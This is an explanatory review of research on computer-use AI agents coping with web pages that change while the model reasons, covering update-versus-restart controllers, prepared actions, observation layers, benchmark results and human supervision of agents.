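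A faster model could fix both problems, but Chen and Wang showed that the balloon task doesn't require one. They kept the timing of the model call, the final choice and the click the same, and changed only which observation the click position came from. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, every click based on the first observation missed and every click based on the latest one hit.

Scores of 0% and 100% partly reflect the speeds and deadlines the researchers chose, because a model with a steady response time will pass or fail nearly every trial. The paper's introduction gives a less extreme result, in which an agent that plans with one model and locates targets with another fell from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live. The introduction doesn't specify the task or the deadline, so we can't use this result to estimate how much a typical agent's score would drop.

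### Keep, restart or update

When the balloon moves before the click is final, the software has three options. It can keep the original click, restart the model on a newer screenshot, or update the coordinates without asking the model again. Chen and Wang compared all three with Qwen3.8-27B, running 100 trials for each result:

| What changes | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
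| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| A new code replaces the old one once | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Named balloon moves among others at 8 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 99% |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click still hit it, but restarting the action caused a miss. At 4 pixels per second, both the original and restarted clicks missed. Restarting was reliable only when the page changed once and then stayed still.

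Chen and Wang say restarting fails at 2 pixels per second because of the extra delay, up to 6.1 seconds. That explanation seems incomplete, because the second call starts from a newer screenshot, and in 6.1 seconds the balloon drifts about 12 pixels, hardly more than the 11 or so that the original click tolerated. The trigger for restarting may matter more. The software restarts the model when the balloon has moved 6 pixels, which at this speed takes three seconds, less than the length of one call. If it restarts every time, the agent never finishes, much as a visible countdown can block an agent that stops after any change. Chen and Wang don't say whether restarts repeat. At 1 pixel per second, the balloon moves only about 5 pixels during a call, so the software may never have restarted the model.

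An update took a median of 1.2 milliseconds, and the check took 0.04 milliseconds when nothing needed changing. These short delays leave little time for the page to change again.

On a web page, an element click still works when the button moves, so the Displaced Button task should cause little difficulty for an agent that clicks that way. Updating the action during preparation also handles a login code that has been replaced, and it works in programs that have no DOM.

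### When the choice itself is wrong

Tracking the "Buy" button's position can't help the agent when a buy signal turns into a sell signal, because clicking that button would place the wrong order. In the Live version of this task, the signal reversed after two seconds and success fell from 100% to 0%, although the orders arrived in time.

Chronotope discards the order and runs the model again. This requires another model call, so it helps only if the new signal lasts long enough for the agent to act on it. The published comparison of keeping, restarting and updating does not include this task, so there is no figure for how often a new decision succeeds. If the signal reverses after the order is final but before it arrives, the controller can do nothing.

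The same distinction applies to shopping. An agent entering a login code only has to copy it, so replacing an old code with the new one is safe. But for the plane ticket with a $600 limit, the price was part of the reason for clicking "Buy", so software that refreshed the price and went ahead could exceed the limit. Likewise, an agent can still choose a Tuesday delivery slot that has moved down the list once it has the new position, but it has to reconsider if the slot changes to Thursday. A general-purpose updater would have to identify which facts on the page the choice depended on.

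### How Chronotope works and why it is faster

One step of the controller runs like this:

1. While the model computes, the software keeps capturing the screen, discards duplicates and adds the rest to a compact history. The history also records past choices and the observations behind them.
2. The model reads the history and proposes an action.
3. An updater compares the proposal with the newest relevant observation. It keeps the action, replaces an outdated position or value, or sends the task back to the model for a new decision.
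4. The software makes the action final and sends it.

The controller can also leave a position blank until the third step and fill it in from the newest observation.

When both agents used the same 27B model, Chronotope's median response time was 85.5% lower than that of Agent S3, an existing computer-use agent. Neither agent succeeded in the Live trials when it had one second to respond. With eight seconds, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. With 16 seconds, Chronotope again succeeded in every trial, and Agent S3 succeeded in 88%.

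Chronotope is faster than Agent S3 mainly because its model writes less, not because it corrects actions. Agent S3 has the model check the previous step, describe the screen and write out a plan, and makes two further calls to locate the target. Of the 85.5 percentage points saved, shorter model output accounts for 61.4, faster target location for 16.2, and shorter input for 7.1. Running Chronotope's control software on the graphics processor cut the total time by only 2.4%, or 47 milliseconds. These figures imply a response time of about 2 seconds for Chronotope and 13 for Agent S3. The plain Qwen agent in the notification test took 5.3 seconds, so Chronotope's advantage over a simpler agent would be smaller.

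Chen and Wang acknowledge the main limitation, which is that they wrote the updates for particular tasks. Code that tracks a balloon, for example, can't find a delivery date on an unfamiliar site. The five tasks are also much simpler than a purchase, and updating doesn't guarantee success with every model. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, it raised the success rate for a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second from 0% to 69%.

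There is little evidence from longer tasks. On DynaCU-Bench, Li and Shi's collection of tasks on changing screens, Chronotope completed 41 of 100 tasks with no stored history and 49 with its best history setting, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper claims higher success rates on this benchmark but gives no score for another controller. All these results come from one research team, and nobody else has repeated them.

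### New information during reasoning

A more general approach would be to show the model the changed page while it is still reasoning and let it work out what to revise. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with maths and programming problems. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning, inserted a correction to the problem, and let it continue.

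Late corrections reduced accuracy by up to 60%. In roughly 80% of the errors after a correction, the model treated the new information as doubtful and failed to use it properly. The researchers then added a sentence, written as the model's own words, stating that the update came from the user and was correct. This removed the problem on two easier sets of maths questions but not on harder maths or programming. Continuing after a correction usually took fewer tokens than starting again.

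Developers can't insert information into the reasoning of a web agent that runs on a closed model, because the company behind the model doesn't allow it. For this reason, Wu and colleagues mainly tested models with freely available weights. The corrections in their tests were all genuine, but text on a web page may come from someone trying to mislead the agent, so telling the model to trust every update would be risky.

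Training can make a model better at using information that arrives while it is reasoning. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the games Frogger and Snake. The games advanced each time the model produced a set number of tokens, whether or not it had acted. With 200 tokens per move, showing the model each new state during its reasoning raised its Snake score from 0.56 to 0.94 out of 1. With 50 tokens, the gain was only 0.05, but a training schedule that began slowly and gradually sped up brought the score to 0.85.

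In Frogger, a model has to reason long enough to choose a good move but still act in time. In a version of the game the agents had not seen, with 50 tokens per move, a model trained on a game that waits for each move never won, because cars hit it while it was still reasoning. A model with a fixed reasoning limit always acted in time but often chose badly, and won 24.2% of games. The model that Schneider and colleagues trained with all their methods won 69.3%. These are simple games with few possible actions, and the researchers measured time in tokens instead of seconds, so the gains may not carry over to web pages.

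*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes a system that splits the work between two processes. One keeps planning, while the other quickly chooses an action near the end of each time step. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, this system handled the fastest games better than a model trained only on games that wait for the player to act, but did much worse than their own system.

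### Decisions prepared in advance

An agent could prepare for the trading signal by planning beforehand to click "Buy" if it is a buy signal and "Sell" if it is a sell signal. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, built an agent that works this way. While the screen isn't changing, the model writes a short list of conditions, each with an action and a deadline. Software compares frames 30 times a second. When the picture changes, the model only has to pick the matching condition, and the software carries out the action. If no condition matches, the agent takes no action and plans again.

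In the main test, a prompt briefly asks for one of three keys. The agent knows the three possibilities but not which key the prompt will request. Each row below gives successes out of 42 trials:

| Time allowed | Ordinary agent | Prepared agent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 0 | 28 |
| 650 milliseconds | 21 | 33 |
| 700 milliseconds | 37 | 40 |

The researchers originally chose 700 milliseconds as their main test, but the difference there could be due to chance. They then named 650 milliseconds as the main test before running new trials, and the table gives that later result. The difference was larger in 126 pairs of trials with a second model at 600 milliseconds, where the prepared agent succeeded 77.8% of the time and the ordinary one 34.1%.

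The prepared agent did better because it had finished the slow part of its reasoning before the prompt appeared. Two comparison agents also planned ahead, but neither succeeded in any trial. One planned a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the prompt, and the other predicted two steps ahead but still had to generate its action after the prompt appeared.

Dong and colleagues calculated that the agent would need about 2.4 seconds of quiet to do this, with 1.9 seconds for nearly all of its planning calls to finish and a safety margin of 0.5. It failed every trial with one second or less. With two seconds, it succeeded in 36 of 42 trials, compared with 37 for the ordinary agent, and with four seconds it succeeded in all 42. Preparation also more than tripled the number of tokens the model produced.

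These agents react in about 0.6 seconds, much faster than most of the agents described earlier. An agent that needs five seconds can benefit from preparation only if its short matching step is fast. With EvoCUA-32B, that step took about 2.5 seconds, and the prepared agent failed all 43 trials while the ordinary agent succeeded in 22. Only two of the six models examined benefited from preparation in the normal set-up. The others were too slow, wrote unusable lists or often chose the wrong condition.

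### When an unexpected change defeats prediction

Prediction works best when the agent can list the possible events and knows the right response to each. For example, it could prepare to click "Stay signed in" if a familiar timeout warning appears. It can't prepare to type a code it hasn't seen or click a button whose position it doesn't know.

Results on 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench fit this pattern. The ordinary agent completed seven and the prepared agent six. The four tasks that only the prepared agent completed all involved dashboard deadlines and responses it could plan in advance. The five that only the ordinary agent completed required several steps or depended on a value or position that appeared late. These nine tasks are too few to confirm the pattern, though the split follows directly from the design.

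If an event is missing from the list, the agent should miss the chance to respond, since it does nothing when no condition matches. But a badly written list can cause wrong actions. Dong and colleagues varied how many responses the agent could prepare in a version with five possible keys. The agent never pressed a wrong key with a limit of five, but did so in 12 to 15 of 42 trials with a limit of one, two or seven. The model wrote vague conditions such as "Prompt visible", which matched any prompt, when the limit was too low, and added a catch-all condition with a default action when it was too high. On a shopping site, a similar rule to click "OK" whenever a dialog appears could make the agent accept an unwanted charge.

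*PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores recurring disturbances and predicts the layout each possible action would produce. The stored disturbances should help with a familiar cookie banner, but they can't include a kind of interruption the agent has never encountered.

Combining prepared actions with coordinate updates could address some of the limitations of each. The matching step in Dong and colleagues' agent selects a prepared action but can't supply new coordinates, while Chronotope's updater can supply coordinates but needs an action to correct. A combined agent could decide in advance to click a discount button if one appears, then find the button's position when it does. Neither team tested this combination, and the agent would still need to make a new decision if the button offered something the shopper had not asked for.

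## Watching the page between actions

Updating a pending click helps only if the software can identify what to update. It would not alert an agent to a £5 discount code that appeared and vanished while the model was computing. To catch the code, something has to watch the page between snapshots and report what appears. That could be extra software around an ordinary model, a model that accepts video, or the shopper.

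### An observation layer

Li and Shi built a layer of software that sits between the browser and an existing model, which needs no retraining. It collects three kinds of material:

- Frames: the software captures the screen about three times a second and discards a frame if fewer than 1% of its pixels have changed since the last one it kept. The model receives up to five of these frames per step, along with the usual screenshot.
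- Speech: when the sound is loud enough, a speech-recognition program transcribes it. Each transcript overlaps the previous one by about 3.5 seconds, because a step can end in the middle of a sentence.
- Written descriptions: in the same reply as its action, the model briefly describes what is new on the screen. The software later drops old images to save space but keeps these notes.

The 1% rule detects pop-ups better than price changes. Like the limits in Xu's check, it is too coarse to register a single changed digit, so the layer would miss a price that rose and fell back between two screenshots. The layer also doesn't stop an action that the model is already preparing. It reports changes at the next step, which is soon enough for the model to enter the discount code at checkout but too late to prevent a click on a button that has moved.

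In one recorded run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to count how many of five customer reviews in a rotating carousel contained the word "excellent". No screenshot could show more than one complete review.

1. The model saw the second review, noted that it didn't contain the word, and clicked.
2. It saw the fifth review, again without the word, and clicked once more. The software had captured one extra frame.
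3. It saw the first review, which did contain the word. One of two extra frames showed part of another customer's review as the carousel moved. The model answered "2", which was correct.

The notes let the model combine evidence from pictures taken at different times. But the published notes mention only four of the five reviews, one of them partly visible, so they don't show how the model reached its total.

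### Results on DynaCU-Bench

Li and Shi tested the layer on DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks in ten families, such as following a meeting, reading a live dashboard or accepting a cookie banner before it disappears. A run ended after 15 steps or when the time ran out. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for the two Qwen models are calculated with the same formula that Li and Shi used for the others.

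| Model | Ordinary agent | With the layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 (29–48) | 82 (73–88) | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 (28–47) | 57 (47–66) | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 (14–30) | 69 (59–77) | 48 |
| Grok-4 | 4 (2–10) | 25 (18–34) | 21 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 (12–27) | 55 (45–64) | 37 |
| Fara-7B | 17 (11–26) | 34 (26–44) | 17 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22 (15–31) | 64 (54–73) | 42 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 18 (12–27) | 42 (33–52) | 24 |
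| Added later: Gemini 3 Flash | 36 (27–46) | 45 (36–55) | 9 |
| Added later: Grok-4.3 | 25 (18–34) | 65 (55–74) | 40 |
| Added later: Grok-4-fast | 19 (13–28) | 47 (38–57) | 28 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 17 to 48 points for the original eight models. Its first figure reports 9 to 48 points because it also includes Gemini 3 Flash, whose gain could be due to chance.

Each score comes from one run of the 100 tasks. When Li and Shi ran Claude with the layer twice more, it scored 78 and 76, so its first score of 82 is probably a little high. Changing the set-up can affect scores much more than repeating a run. GPT-5.4 with the full layer scored 57 in the main test but 70 in a later comparison that used a different service to access the model.

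Li and Shi published results by task family for five of the models. Added together, they give a score out of 50 for each family:

| Task family | Ordinary agents | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | 0 | 31 |
| Phone calls | 3 | 33 |
| Meetings | 8 | 32 |
| Spoken interviews | 25 | 34 |
| Brief messages | 10 | 34 |
| Screen recordings | 20 | 34 |
| Dashboards | 19 | 32 |
| Carousels | 18 | 30 |
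| Shared documents | 13 | 28 |
| Games | 15 | 9 |

The four families built around speech account for 94 of the 166 extra completions. An ordinary agent can't hear, so any way of giving it the words should help a great deal. Completions in the other six families still rose substantially, from 95 to 167 out of 300, and brief messages improved most.

Li and Shi also made 12 tasks from material such as Aesop's fables and real recordings of computer terminals. Claude completed 11 of them both with and without the layer. The ordinary agent got all nine spoken tasks right without hearing anything, so it must have found or guessed the answers some other way. This test therefore can't show whether the layer works on real material.

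### How much of the gain comes from watching

The layer changes more than what the agent sees between steps. It also gives the model a list of the page's buttons, links and fields. Li and Shi added the parts one at a time with Claude:

| What the model receives | Tasks completed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The instruction and a screenshot | 16 |
| Also a record of earlier steps (the ordinary agent) | 38 |
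| Also the list of page elements | 57 |
| Also frames from between steps | 58 |
| Also speech transcripts | 64 |
| Also written descriptions | 82 |

The element list raised the score by 19 points without any extra watching. It also helped on 50 silent tasks with pages that never change, where Claude's score rose from 43 to 50 even though the software captured only seven extra frames across all of them.

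Without frames from between steps, the agent scored 57, and adding them at that stage gained one point. This helps explain why the method of choosing frames made so little difference. Li and Shi compared five methods, including random choice and a filter that measures how much a picture's content has changed, and all five scored between 56 and 58. This comparison could hardly have shown one method to be better than another, though they conclude from it that any frame from between steps is enough to end the agent's blindness.

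Written descriptions added 18 points, the largest gain after the element list. Surprisingly, podcasts, meetings and phone calls gained 19 tasks in total, while carousels and brief messages gained none. The descriptions probably helped because writing them made the model state what it had just heard. In one meeting, the model wrote that a new launch date had been announced in the audio.

To test whether the notes also work as a memory, Li and Shi had Claude write them and then deleted them before the next step. Claude scored 74, which suggests that writing the notes added 10 points and keeping them added another 8. The evidence for the 8 points is weak. Five of them come from brief messages, where the score fell from 9 to 4 and then recovered, and Li and Shi themselves attribute that dip to random variation. They also examined ten tasks that the agent completed only when it kept its notes,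 and an earlier note contained the necessary fact in only two of them.

Frames helped more once the model was writing descriptions. Adding frames to the transcripts and descriptions raised Claude's score from 72 to 82.

Su and colleagues later ran the layer without its element list on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that change but need no audio. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, it completed 37.4% of them, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary agent. With Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 34.0% and 34.7%. On brief messages, the software captured an average of only one extra frame every three steps. They found no benefit from the layer's visual watching alone. They were testing a competing system and used different models, but their test is the closest thing to an independent check.

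### When extra frames do harm

Gemini 3 Flash scored 57 with the element list, transcripts and descriptions. Adding frames lowered its score to 45. Li and Shi suspected that extra images of any kind make this model worse at placing its actions, so they replaced the frames with pictures of random noise on 50 visual tasks:

| Extra images | Tasks completed out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Frames from between steps | 18 |
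| Random noise | 17 |
| Copies of the current screenshot | 20 |

The results fit that explanation, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The full results also complicate it, because nine of the twelve tasks lost after adding frames were in the speech families. In Claude's runs, the software captured no frames during phone calls and interviews, and few during podcasts. Unless Gemini 3 Flash's runs differed, extra images can explain the losses in meetings but not those in phone calls, interviews or podcasts.

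On the 60 tasks without speech, Gemini 3 Flash completed 26 without the layer and 19 with the full layer. With its best version of the layer it completed 22, so all of the layer's benefit for this model came from hearing.

Performance on games suffered because the layer adds processing time. Claude's ordinary agent spent about a quarter of a second per step processing observations, and the layer raised this to 2.5 seconds. That is too slow for a reaction game, though it is fast enough for a slow dashboard.

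Because the layer's agents needed fewer steps, the total time and cost changed less than the delay per step would suggest:

| Model | Time per task | Cost of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6 → 46.2 seconds | $2.72 → $1.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.6 → 50.6 seconds | $3.23 → $2.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3 → 61.9 seconds | $0.32 → $0.16 |

### A small model that decides when to look

NightWatch, the system Su and colleagues were testing, is built around the small monitoring model described earlier, which can interrupt the main model or cancel an outdated action. Software captures the screen ten times a second, and when something changes, the small model answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the page is still loading. NightWatch can also end the pause after an action as soon as the page has settled. In the ordinary agent's desktop runs, half the screens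 settled within 1.22 seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 15.8 seconds, so no fixed pause would suit them all.

On one test page, error messages appear one after another and the agent has to report the third code. The agent took its snapshot after 6.5 seconds, when only two codes had appeared. At 7.9 seconds, while the main model was still reasoning, a third message appeared and NightWatch interrupted. The new snapshot contained the code, and the agent submitted it.

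That success is not typical of brief messages. On the ten tasks of this kind, NightWatch completed 33.3% of runs and the ordinary agent 36.7%. Across all 49 changing web tasks, NightWatch completed 44.2% and the ordinary agent 39.5% when MiMo-V2.6-Flash chose the actions, but NightWatch brought no gain with Qwen3.8-27B. Even the gain with MiMo-V2.6-Flash is uncertain, because Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary agent's two-second pause in their own software and that version scored only 33.3% on the 49 tasks. The two versions of the same method differed by 6.2 percentage points, more than NightWatch's gain of 4.7.

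The time savings are clearer. On desktop tasks, NightWatch cut the time spent outside the main model's reasoning by a third, from 197 to 133 seconds per task. Total time fell by only 8%, from 666 to 615 seconds, because reasoning took up most of it. The main model's cost rose slightly, from 2.10 to 2.16 cents per task, and the small model needs its own graphics processor.

NightWatch can restart the main model's reasoning but can't speed it up. Of the 49 web tasks, 21 failed in every run, with or without NightWatch. On those tasks, the main model spent 9.1 seconds computing per step, which was often longer than the message or game position lasted.

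### Agents that take in video

A model that processes video continuously could avoid this delay. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, which receives the screen at 30 frames a second and produces key presses and mouse movements without writing out any reasoning first. The company trained it on part of a collection of 11 million hours of screen recordings. A separate model had inferred the key presses and mouse movements from the recordings.

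The company reports a delay of 11 milliseconds between capturing the screen and acting. It achieved this partly by running the model close to the computers it controls. A new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so if the 11 milliseconds include the model's computation, FDM-1 could respond to a change in under 50 milliseconds, much faster than a person.

Video normally uses many tokens. Standard Intelligence says that FDM-1 fits an hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, whereas ordinary models use that many on one minute at the same frame rate. The company does not give a price.

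These are the company's own figures. In demonstrations, FDM-1 shaped a gear in a 3D design program, found a bug in a mock banking app by exploring it, and steered a car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys. Internal tests covered typing, hitting targets, memory and operating interfaces. Neither the demonstrations nor the tests show whether FDM-1 can follow a shopping instruction such as "buy the kettle and use any discount", and the company describes training on instructions as a later stage.

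Continuous perception alone may not be enough for a web agent. Li and Shi tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, a voice model that processes sound as it arrives, on 12 spoken tasks. It transcribed the speech almost perfectly but completed only two tasks, because it couldn't find the right field on the page. When given the list of page elements, it completed 11.

Web agents still commonly use screenshots in 2026. Alibaba's *Qwen-CUA* (2026), for example, receives screenshots and can request a new one or wait for the page to update.

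### People supervising an agent

A shopper who watches the agent work can see the page between its snapshots. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how well people oversee agents this way, though with manipulative designs rather than sudden page changes. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern.

In the first phase, six agents attempted all 16 tasks. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopping to ask the user in the other five.

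In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. To simulate supervision, they watched a recording of Operator at work beside a text panel with its plan. They could pause the video, approve the agent's actions by letting the video continue, or skip the task if they disagreed.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. About 11 people saw each task in each condition, so one person's result changes a score by roughly nine percentage points.

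Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In 11 of the tasks, Operator had avoided the dark pattern without help in the first phase, so a supervisor had only to let the video run. The five tasks in which it had stopped to ask are a better test of the person:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
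| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The average avoidance rate rose from 33% to 54%, so people supervising the agent still fell for almost half of these designs. Skipping a task also counted as avoiding the trap. Participants often skipped when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't spotted the dark pattern. Skipping protected them, but it also meant the order wasn't placed.

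Supervisors also noticed slightly less, reporting no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Eight said they switched between the plan and the video and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

### What supervision modes ask of the shopper

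Tang and colleagues describe two ways users could supervise Operator in 2025. In its watch mode, a user could follow the agent, take over and hand control back. Operator also requested confirmation before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. In the tests, it stopped before creating an account or sharing a location, and Claude's computer-use agent stopped before accepting terms of service. The four agents built with the Browser Use library gave up only when a task had become impossible. Qwen-CUA has an action for requesting information or confirmation, and the model determines when to use it.

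These confirmations depend on the kind of action, not on whether the page has changed. The agent will ask a shopper to confirm an order on a page that hasn't changed for a minute, but may not ask before clicking an ordinary link that an advertisement has just covered.

A person with a live view can help most easily with messages the agent misses. The discount code in the kettle example stayed up for two and a half seconds, long enough for someone looking at the page to read it. They could pass it on at any time before payment, even after the agent's next click.

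Preventing a wrong click is harder. Suppose the ticket price rises from $500 to $700 two seconds before the agent clicks "Buy". The watcher has time to react only if they are looking at the price, remember the $600 limit and realise that the agent is about to buy. The agent may not display its chosen action until the model has finished, and the click can then happen before a person can react. The supervision study can't show how often people would prevent the click, because its pages didn't change unexpectedly and its participants could pause the recording.

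Having to watch an agent constantly also removes much of the reason for using one. The ordinary agent in Su and colleagues' desktop tests took about 11 minutes per task, and a supervisor would have to watch the whole time to catch a message lasting two seconds.

Confirmation is less tiring, and the agent doesn't act until the person answers. But the page can change while they decide. If a relevant change happens every 20 seconds on average, as in the earlier example, there is a 78% chance of at least one change while a shopper takes 30 seconds to approve an order. The software therefore needs to check the page after the shopper approves, and ask again if the price or delivery date has changed.
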